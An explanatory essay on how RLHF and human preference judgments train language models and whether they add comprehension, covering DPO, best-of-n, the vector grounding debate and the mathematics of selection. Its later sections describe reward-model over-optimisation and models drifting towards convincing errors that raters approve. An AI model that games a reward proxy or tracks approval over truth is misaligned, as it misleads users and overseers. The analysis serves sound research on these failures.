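# How far human evaluation and selection of model outputs improves machine comprehension beyond pattern-matching

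## How human judgments train a model, and what would count as comprehension

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Companies turn such models into assistants like ChatGPT in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of existing text. Everything after that is called post-training. In its best-known part, people compare the model's answers and pick the better one, and developers use those judgments to change the model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

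Models that have gone through the second phase are much easier to use, but researchers disagree about whether they also understand more. Some hold the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability and that later training mainly selects a manner of answering. Others think that many thousands of human judgments of good and bad answers can teach a model something about the subject itself. The dispute is hard to settle without knowing what information a model gets from these judgments and what "understand" means.

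### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could follow. The training program looks up the token that did follow and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch of text. To write something new, the system draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that this training approximates a whole distribution of possible continuations, from which any one reply is a single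 sample, rather than filling a table with canned replies.

A model at this stage is a base model, with no particular tendency to treat a question as a request. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) explains that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions often come in lists. Lambert also gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" as an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about a governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

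Both models got the president right, so the example gives no evidence that Tülu 3 knows more about presidents. Most people would still say it gave the more intelligent answer, and could easily mistake that for greater knowledge.

### The pipeline on one question

An example prompt is "Why does the Moon change shape over a month?" The correct answer is that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon orbits the Earth. A common wrong answer is that the Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon, which is what happens in a lunar eclipse. The steps below follow *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The same method set the pattern for ChatGPT. Later training methods add many more stages but still include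 these steps.

Training on human judgments begins with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the replies they would want to see. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and others from users of OpenAI's interface. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate these replies. The penalty is the same −log p as in pretraining, although developers normally count it only on the answer's tokens. For the Moon prompt, this pushes the model token by token towards one contractor's wording. More broadly, it trains the model to answer prompts.

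Next, the fine-tuned model produces between four and nine answers to the Moon prompt and a contractor ranks them, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this step. Suppose answer A gives the sunlight explanation in stiff prose, and answer B gives the shadow explanation warmly, with an analogy. A contractor who knows the astronomy will choose A, but one who doesn't, and who has a long queue of other answers to read, could easily choose B. Lambert, who had done such ratings himself, described the task in an earlier newsletter post, Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works*, as reading two coherent answers of several paragraphs and picking one, normally on style, with fact-checking for only part of the data, if any. In the InstructGPT project, two contractors agreed on a pair 72.6% of the time.

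People are too slow to judge every answer that the next stage will generate, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. They take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train that number, the score r, to predict the rankings. The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley–Terry model:

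P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training minimises −log of the probability the formula gives to the person's actual choice. With A one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

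(The 73% here has nothing to do with the 72.6% agreement between contractors. If two people each pick A independently with a probability of 73%, they agree only about 61% of the time. To get agreement of 72.6%, on the simplifying assumption that every pair is equally hard, each would have to pick the favourite about 84% of the time, which is a score difference of roughly 1.6.)

The formula contains no term for truth. If most raters choose the shadow explanation, a reward model that fits their choices well will score that explanation higher, which is correct under the training objective. What the raters know about astronomy affects the score only through their choices. The InstructGPT reward models did not predict raters' choices especially well. In a cross-validation experiment, they predicted the preferences of the contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those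 of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

In the reinforcement learning stage the people drop out altogether. Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

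KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, here the supervised fine-tuned model. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. An answer that has become ten times as likely has a log ratio of 2.3, so with β = 0.1 its penalty is 0.23 points. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one allows it to move further towards high-scoring answers. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgment, and optimising against it without restraint produces answers that score well but that people dislike.

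This gives the model very little information about the Moon, because it gets only one number for an entire answer. If the answer explains the geometry properly but gets the length of the month wrong, the number doesn't identify the mistake. Over many answers, the algorithm can still find which features go with high scores. These could include explaining the phases by the angle of sunlight, but also sounding confident or having a friendly opening.

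### Other ways to use a judgment

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to drop the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the new model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r shows that an answer's score equals β times the log ratio of its new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Substituting this score into the preference formula gives a penalty on the model's own probabilities, −log sigmoid(β × [log ratio of the chosen answer − log ratio of the rejected one]). With this method, called DPO, developers can minimise the penalty directly on stored pairs, without sampling or reinforcement learning. Because only the gap between the log ratios matters, training can lower the probability of both answers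 as long as the rejected one falls further, so the correct account of the Moon may end up less likely than before. Lambert says the practical effect of this is not well understood. He also reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, though it remains popular because it is so much simpler.

In best-of-n selection, the system draws n answers to the Moon prompt, a reward model or a person scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model's weights do not change, so any improvement comes from choosing among answers the model could already write. This makes the method a useful baseline for judging training. If a trained model does no better than best-of-n applied to its predecessor, the training may have done little more than make the predecessor's best answers the usual ones. Rejection sampling, a related method, does change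 the weights. Developers draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune the model to imitate them.

A written critique can give more information than a choice between two answers, which gives at most one bit. A critic can write, for example, that the second paragraph confuses the moon's phases with an eclipse. But a sentence is harder to turn into a training signal. One way is to have a person or the model itself revise the answer using the critique, then fine-tune the model on the revision. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model also writes the critiques, based on a list of principles that people wrote. Critiques can also help without any training. Ouyang and colleagues mention work from 2022 that improved GPT-3's results by adding people's written feedback to its prompts.

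### Three signals under one name

People often say "RLHF" when they mean all of post-training. This causes a lot of confusion about comprehension, because post-training uses at least three different signals.

Imitation gives the model a specific answer to copy. That answer can pass on the writer's facts and ways of reasoning, but it never indicates what to avoid. With human judgments, people say which of the model's own attempts is better instead of supplying an answer, and the rejected attempt also counts as evidence. Automatically checked rewards come from a program that tests the output against a known solution or runs the code. A program cannot grade an explanation of the Moon's phases, but it can check the answer to "What fraction of the Moon's visible disc is lit at first quarter?" It will accept "one half" whether the model used sound geometry or made a lucky guess, but persuasive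 wording will not affect the result.

In Lambert's account, imitation teaches format and basic instruction-following, preference training mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability, and checked rewards raise performance in subjects where a program can check the answer. His view has shifted slightly since the Interconnects post, which listed adding basic capabilities among the things that RLHF does not do. The account is a practitioner's summary, not an experiment, but it explains why we learn little about human judgment in particular by comparing released models before and after training. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million examples to imitate, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checked answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, and its final stage mixed checked rewards with preference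 scores. If either model beats its base model at physics, any of the three signals could be responsible.

The name of the algorithm also doesn't show whether humans judged the outputs. Some researchers take an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, the same kind used for human preferences, and train it on pairs that no human compared. The "preferred" answer in each pair is the one that matches the answer key.

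Even when the signal is a preference, it may not come from a person. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a rating by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Most of the popular public datasets for DPO therefore contain an AI model's choices. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models from 2025, the label depended on which model had written the answer. The chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion. Developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria for a given prompt against which an AI model grades each answer. AI models often write the rubrics as well, so people may contribute only the general guidelines.

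Replacing human judgments with AI ones has a drawback. As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human data noisy with little bias and AI data consistent but biased. For example, AI judges are known to favour their own outputs. Noise averages out over many comparisons, but a model learns a consistent bias. The rule somewhat understates human bias, because raters who all believe that Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases are biased too, and more data from them won't help. Lambert does not think that AI ratings have fully replaced human ones, and he reports that much of the industry regards its human data as a major technical advantage. Still, a result about "preference training" is evidence about human feedback only if people made the judgments.

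### What would count as comprehension

Everything a neural network does is pattern-matching in one sense, so the question needs a narrower definition. Pattern-matching means success that depends on surface regularities and fails when they change but the problem stays the same. Comprehension means success that survives such changes and depends on internal states that track the subject matter and help produce the answer. Both are matters of degree, and a model may comprehend one topic, such as the Moon's phases, but not a related one, such as the tides.

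This definition is close to what Lin calls functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but it is stricter because it also covers how the model arrives at the answer. Lin argues that current models have a substantial amount of functional understanding in bounded domains. He also argues that RLHF alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter over an untouched core. Human feedback could therefore, in principle, improve or worsen comprehension, and whether it does is an empirical question. Three tests follow from the definition.

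One test of comprehension is whether a model still succeeds when the surface form of a question changes. The Moon question can be put in Portuguese, moved to an invented planet with a single moon, or asked by a user who insists that the Earth's shadow is to blame. A model that has only linked the usual wording of the question to the usual wording of the answer should start to fail. But models, particularly base models, can also fail by not answering at all. Contractors preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt with a few examples to put it into an answering mode. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from getting the model to respond in the right format. Tools can also skew a comparison. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected an existing model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a benchmark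 where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A fair comparison has to hold the tools and the help in the prompt constant.

One test of comprehension is whether a model's internal states track the subject matter. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Information about something that is encoded in the activations is called a representation. Researchers look for representations with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a property from the activations, such as which side of the Moon the Sun is on in a story that never says so outright. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

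To test whether the model uses those states to produce its answer, researchers have to change them. In activation patching, they replace internal states in one run with those from another, such as a run on a story in which the Sun is on the opposite side, and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, those states help cause the answer. If the answer stays the same, the probe may have found real information that plays no part in answering, or the model may also hold that information somewhere else.

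The last two tests matter because human feedback could improve answers in two different ways. It could build a representation that the base model lacked, or it could change the readout, which is how the model turns information it already represents into an answer. DeepSeek-R1 roughly illustrates a change in readout. Its developers trained it under Chinese state rules, and in the official app it refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives the party line. According to Lin, part of this censorship is in the weights, and independent researchers who edited out the parameters most associated with it reported that the resulting model answered such questions and kept most of its benchmark performance. Most likely, the model had the information all along. Post-training can presumably also help by connecting an answer to knowledge that the base model seldom used. That may be a gain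 in comprehension by the definition above, if it holds up when the wording changes, but the model has not learned a new fact or concept.

The three tests measure what a system can do and which of its states are responsible, so they do not settle whether it has conscious understanding. Lin holds that current systems lack it, and he distinguishes functional understanding from the embodied, experienced kind that people have. Someone who disagrees with him about consciousness could still accept every test result.

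## The philosophical argument that selection by people gives a model's states meaning

Because a model has learned only from text, one can question whether anything inside it is about the Moon at all, let alone whether human feedback helps it understand the Moon's phases. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some of a model's activations are about things in the world, and that training on human judgments is the clearest way for them to become so. If they are right, human feedback does more than change a model's style, though their argument shows less about comprehension than one might expect.

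### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose a learner who knows no Chinese has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, never to an apple or a moon. A Chinese speaker can understand the dictionary because they already know what many of the words mean. Harnad thought the symbols in the AI programs of the time likewise had meaning only for the people who interpreted them.

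Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers), and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that using vectors doesn't by itself give a model's states meaning, since closeness between vectors is just another relation between words. They ask how vectors could have intrinsic meaning, their term for meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

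In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. It cannot connect the signal "coconut" with a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has learned only the form of the messages, and that the same is true of a model trained on text alone.

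They also expected an unfamiliar request, such as how to build a coconut catapult, to expose the octopus. This prediction has held up poorly, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus now passes every test by telegraph, so the intuition that it means nothing by "coconut" can no longer be supported by pointing to a test it fails.

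### When a state is about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière find five uses of "grounding" in the literature and keep only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. The other four connect a word to other words, to a sensory image in the same mind, to an entry in a database or to another speaker's use of it. Each leaves open what makes the other words, the image, the entry or the other speaker's word about anything.

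They explain this connection using teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers first developed for animals. Cojocariu (2026) describes its standard example, a frog, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* before criticising the argument. Cells in the frog's eye fire when a fly crosses its view, and the tongue strikes. Frogs whose cells reliably detected flies ate better and left more offspring than frogs whose cells fired at shadows, so the function of the firing is to signal flies. If the cells fire at a pellet, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as prey.

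The theory sets two conditions for a state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, meaning that it varies with it because of some causal connection. Many things meet this condition without representing anything, such as smoke, which carries information about fire, and tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Second, evolution or learning must have kept the state because it carried useful information. This history gives the state a function, without which it could not malfunction. The theory explains error this way, as any account of meaning must.

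For language models, the argument goes like this:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process kept it for carrying that information.
2. Text carries information about the world, so states that form during training on text can carry it too.
3. Training on judgments of factual accuracy keeps states because they carry information about the facts.
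4. Some states of models trained in this way therefore represent the world, and so do the outputs that those states help to produce.

The second premise relies on an indirect connection between a model's weights and the world. People write about the Moon after seeing it, or after reading others who have, so their sentences depend on what the Moon does. Training on those sentences then shapes the weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as the easy part of the argument, because informational connections are so common. Williams (2025) questions it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, pointing out that people often write about absent, past, possible and fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

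The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A base model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends on the text alone. If most of its training pages blamed the Earth's shadow for the Moon's phases, a base model would perform well by doing the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with a toy case in which judges rank pairs of answers solely by which one contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and developers train the model on those rankings with DPO. The shadow explanation now counts as a failure, however common it is in print. Training preserves the internal states that help the model give the correct explanation because of their relation to the facts, so carrying information about those facts becomes their function. They can have this function even if the model is unreliable and still hallucinates, just as the frog sometimes strikes at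 a pellet.

That argument doesn't require people to do the selecting, though. Training with automatically checked rewards also keeps the states that lead to correct answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière even allow that imitating example answers could be enough, because following an instruction often depends on getting facts right. The argument therefore supports selection for correctness, whether by people or by other means. The practical advantage of using people is that they can also judge explanations that no program can check.

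### From the preprint to the published paper

The preprint came out in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT, and its argument relied mainly on RLHF. The abstract singled out models trained this way as the ones able to solve the grounding problem. The paper's other route was the few-shot prompt, which puts a few worked examples before a question. If success at the task in the examples depends on the facts, the model might adopt that standard for the length of the prompt, without any change to its weights.

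The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. Its abstract states the two conditions and claims that language models can meet them, but doesn't mention human feedback. In a summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one. They add, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in domains with strict formal rules.

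There are far more descriptions of situations than situations. Thousands of different sentences can report that the Moon is full. A model could memorise them, but it saves a great deal of capacity by tracking the Moon's phase and working out the sentences from it. Training a model to predict text therefore favours internal states that track whatever produced the text. The paper's example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encode the position on the board and affect the moves it predicts. The paper doesn't assume that open-ended text works the same way, because a game has fixed pieces and exact rules and most subjects don't.

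This addition makes the conclusion easier to defend but makes human feedback less special. In the preprint, a base model without a suitable prompt seemed to have no states with meaning. In the later account, it may already have some, and human judgments extend the standard of truth to subjects where prediction gives it little or no support.

### Resemblance as another route

Williams starts from a different theory, in which a state represents something partly because its structure mirrors that thing's structure. A rat's place cells are the usual example. Each one fires when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected, so the network has roughly the layout of the terrain. In several models of route planning, the rat uses this layout offline to find the shortest way to a goal.

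Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models. In a 2021 study that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of how people perceive colours. Similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest but statistically significant. Another study found directions in activation space along which events line up roughly in date order.

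Williams warns against concluding from this that the models represent colours or dates. Structural matches are so common that a match could be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else. For example, words for similar colours may occur in similar sentences, so the model may match the colours only because it matches how the words are used. For a match to count as representation, the system has to use it in a task, and success in the task has to depend on how good the match is. Cojocariu makes a related point by comparing language models to AI-generated images. A photograph of a cat matches the cat because light from the animal reached the sensor, but he thinks a language model is like a generated image, which can look just as accurate without depicting an actual cat.

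The task a model is performing therefore matters. Williams describes models as text-bound, meaning that their inputs, outputs and training consist only of text, but he makes an exception for human feedback. If the task is only to continue text, a structure that mirrors usage seems enough to explain success. But a rater who marks down an answer for calling turquoise a shade of red is penalising a mistake about colour, even if the sentence sounds natural. An internal map of the colours themselves is then a more plausible explanation of why some answers succeed. Williams considers it an open empirical possibility that text-based models represent the world, and whether they do depends on how they use such maps.

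### Meaning without better answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything. They compare a model's states to cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Those cells represent edges, sometimes wrongly, as when an optical illusion suggests an edge that isn't there, but they don't know anything about edges. Having states with meaning may be necessary for understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think it is sufficient.

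The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure", so it would be odd if it made the difference between meaningful and meaningless states. Base models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the quality of a system's outputs is separate from their meaning. Many simple animals have meaningful states, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any. They argue that even if preference training adds little to a model's abilities, it can change the standard by which the model's states succeed or fail. Someone who accepts the superficial alignment hypothesis could therefore accept their whole argument.

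Their "Swamp LLM" thought experiment is an extreme case of this separation. One model has gone through pretraining and preference training. A second has had no training, but its random starting weights happen to be identical to the first model's trained weights. On their theory, only the first model's states represent the world, because nothing ever selected the second model's states for anything. Yet both models would assign the same probabilities to every answer, and probes and activation patching would give the same results on both. By the definition of comprehension used here, they comprehend equally well.

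A history of human feedback can therefore give a model's states meaning, in this theory's sense, without adding to the model's comprehension. This could easily happen if pretraining has already built a state that tracks where sunlight falls on the Moon, and preference training only strengthens that state's influence on the answer. The state would gain a new function, but the model would gain no information about the Moon and would at most get better at using the information it already had.

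The third premise, that states survive training because they carry information about the facts, is partly empirical. It is false if people preferred answers mainly for their tone or length. Probes and activation patching can help test this.

### What raters actually select for

The objection closest to practice is that raters reward what they believe or like, not what is true. Cojocariu, a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, traces the signal through training. A rater compares a piece of text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. The model never has contact with the thing the text describes.

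The best reply is that selection does not have to be perfect or direct. A rater's beliefs about the Moon partly depend on the Moon, through her own observations or what she learned from astronomers, so her approval carries some information about the truth. But this works only if truth helps explain which answers she approved. A model might have one state that tracks where sunlight falls on the Moon and another that tracks what raters like to hear. Both states help the model score well if the raters know the astronomy, but only the second helps if they all believe that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. Training would then keep the second state because it tracks approval, so that state would be about approval.

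The toy case avoids this problem by assuming that judges rank answers on truth alone. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the claim to domains where preference training emphasised factual accuracy. Ordinary preference data, as Lambert described them, often do not meet that condition. Experiments also show that human judges sometimes approve false answers. So the argument has to be made separately for each subject, and it is strongest where raters know the subject and check the answers.

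### Whether the meaning still belongs to the judges

Cojocariu's deeper objection would apply even to perfect raters. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so its own survival sets the standard for how it represents them. With a language model, the raters are in contact with the world and the model only has to satisfy them. He argues that the model's connection to the world derives from theirs.

The problem probably isn't only that people set the standard, because the same is true of sheepdogs. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, largely by how well the dogs herd, yet few people would conclude that a dog's sense of where the sheep are gets its meaning from the breeder. The important difference is that the dog can see the sheep. Cojocariu also stresses this difference, pointing out that the frog's cells stop firing when the fly leaves, whereas nothing in a text-trained model changes when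 a fire goes out.

Cojocariu illustrates the gap with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "heavy" and "outside" soon shifts, because gravity is 0.38 of Earth's and there is no air to breathe. The model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air. He thinks its associations will begin to change only when the settlers' writing enters a later training corpus.

The example proves less than he wants. Teleosemantics allows for mistakes, and a frog in a tank full of pellets would also keep striking at them. The example also leaves out human feedback. Settlers could change the model's behaviour without a new corpus by marking down its suggestion to go outside. The example does show that the correction has to come through people. If the settlers all shared a false belief about Mars, neither their texts nor their ratings would correct it.

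Harnad (2023) had already made a version of this point in *Vector Grounding?*, a blog reply to the preprint's abstract. He accepts that people learn most words through other words, and he and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 words are enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But he argues that people have to learn those 1,000 by recognising and handling the things they name, because not every word can be grounded through other words. A blind person can learn about colour from what sighted people say, he argues, because the blind person already has other words grounded in direct experience. A text-only model has no such words, and on this view no number of ratings could supply them.

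Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that linking a word to a sensory image doesn't explain what makes the image about an apple. They think information plus selection explains this, in an eye as much as in a language model. They also observe that people know about quarks and ancient cities only through long chains of instruments and testimony, but they concede that a model depends on such chains completely, which is a substantial difference from the biological case. Harnad (who says he only skimmed the paper) is asking for a present ability to pick out apples, so their appeal to a history of selection is unlikely to persuade him.

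The two sides also disagree about what a robot body would add. Harnad thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot might have a chance of meaning what it says. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a body adds nothing unless the results of its actions train the model. SayCan, for example, uses a language model to break a spoken request into steps for a robot, but the model does not learn from whether the robot succeeds. They conclude that this model gains no new connection to the world, although newer robot models that do learn from their actions plausibly would.

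Cojocariu also objects more generally that describing a grounding relation doesn't supply one. He argues that language can only produce concepts about grounding, and that the two conditions are just more concepts. In this form, the objection would count against any theory. A description of digestion doesn't digest food, but it can still be true of a stomach. Similarly, whether a model meets the two conditions depends on how developers trained it. The objection is stronger as a claim that teleosemantics worked for frogs only because they were already in contact with their surroundings, and never explained that contact. But Cojocariu also holds that no evaluation in language can tell real grounding from sufficiently good mastery of text. If so, his kind of grounding makes no difference to how well a model answers a reworded question about the Moon.

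### Thermostats and alien concepts

Two readers of the Brains Blog post thought the conditions were too easy to meet. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Wojciech Kryszak gave the example of a PID controller, a common feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. As with a model, engineers tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour, and a person judges the success.

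The most consistent reply to the thermostat comparison is to accept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that very simple systems can have meaningful states, and they cite work on how artefacts get their functions. A thermostat's sensor could then represent the temperature of a room, and would misrepresent it if someone held a lit match underneath. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about meaning rather than understanding. But if a thermostat can have meaningful states, the fact that human feedback gives them to a model is very weak evidence of comprehension. It matters much more how many such states the model has, how they work together and whether they still guide its answer when the question changes.

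Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise a different difficulty. A model's training is so unlike human life that the contents of its states may not match human concepts. Even Othello-GPT encodes the pieces as "mine" and "yours", whereas a spectator would encode them by colour. Human feedback could leave a model with a state that researchers label "true" but that tracks something like "a well-informed reader would approve this". The two would agree on most questions, so researchers could easily mistake one for the other when they probe the model. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where the true answer and the approved answer differ, such as the Moon prompt with misinformed raters. They would then have to change the state and see whether the model's answer follows truth or approval.

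## What selection by fallible judges can add, worked out mathematically

Raters who approve most true answers and a few false ones can improve a model a great deal, but beyond some point further selection does harm. Algebra shows where the improvement comes from and when the harm starts. It also shows that a model's accuracy can triple without the model learning any new answers, so a higher score after training on human judgments is not by itself evidence of comprehension.

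### Reweighting answers the model can already give

The exact optimum of the RLHF objective, on which DPO also relies, gives each answer y the probability

new(y) = start(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z is the sum of start(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers.

The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(new(y)/start(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it, for any candidate model, into

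β log Z − β × KL(candidate ‖ new)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the candidate equals the model in the formula, so that model is the best one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

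The formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays there whatever its reward. But a rare answer can become much more likely. With β = 0.1, an answer that starts at 0.1% and scores one point more than all the others ends up at 96%, because its odds are multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000.

That is the theoretical optimum, but in practice the training program can score an answer only after sampling it. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples (1 − 0.999^16), and it takes 693 samples to raise that chance to 50%. If the answer doesn't appear, best-of-16 selection cannot pick it, and a round of reinforcement learning on those 16 samples cannot reward it directly.

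The best reply is that the formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a model explains the Moon's phases by the direction of sunlight in three attempts out of ten, but explains the phases of Venus that way in only one out of a thousand. Rewarding the good Moon answers changes weights that also produce the Venus answers. The right explanation of Venus could then become common even if no rater saw it. Filtering a fixed model's outputs cannot do this, so training can in principle add more than filtering. But a mistake that raters approved, or a friendly tone, can spread between prompts in the same way, and only experiments can show what spreads.

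### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and raters approve 90% of those answers. Another 70% of its answers are plainly wrong, and raters approve 20% of them. The remaining 10% are wrong but convincing, and raters approve 95% of them. Developers keep the approved answers, retrain the model until it produces the three kinds of answer in exactly the same proportions as the approved set, and repeat.

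Each round multiplies a share by its approval rate and rescales. In the first round the three products are 0.18, 0.14 and 0.095, which add up to 0.415, so the correct share becomes 0.18/0.415, or 43%. After k rounds, each share is proportional to

starting share × approval rate^k

| Rounds | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 42% |
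| 1 | 43% | 34% | 23% | 68% |
| 2 | 58% | 10% | 32% | 85% |
| 3 | 61% | 2% | 36% | 90% |
| 10 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 92% |
| 20 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 93% |

The early gain comes from removing plainly wrong answers. By the third round few of these are left, and the raters' slight preference for convincing errors over correct answers begins to have the larger effect. From the thirteenth round on, convincing errors outnumber correct answers. Overall approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only approval would not notice the problem.

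The long-run outcome depends on which kind of answer raters approve most often, even if the margin is small. If raters approved the convincing errors 85% of the time instead of 95%, they would still make many mistakes, but the share of correct answers would keep growing and reach 78% after ten rounds.

This procedure is a special case of the reweighting formula. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate, k rounds give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/k. Running more rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty. A strong penalty or stopping early can leave the model near its peak.

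### Over-optimization in real language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall. Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

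Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n selection: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast the score improves at first, and b sets how soon the gain reverses. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. The best-of-n formula came from data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty gave about the same gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

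Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would still raise the gold score, though by less than if there were no noise. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to the proxy's behaviour on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

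In this experiment the gold model is right by definition, so the decline comes entirely from the proxy's errors in copying it. In the three-answer example, the judges are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out judges' errors, such as labellers choosing answers that only appear to do what they want. A reward model that perfectly matched human judges' choices could therefore still make a language model worse.

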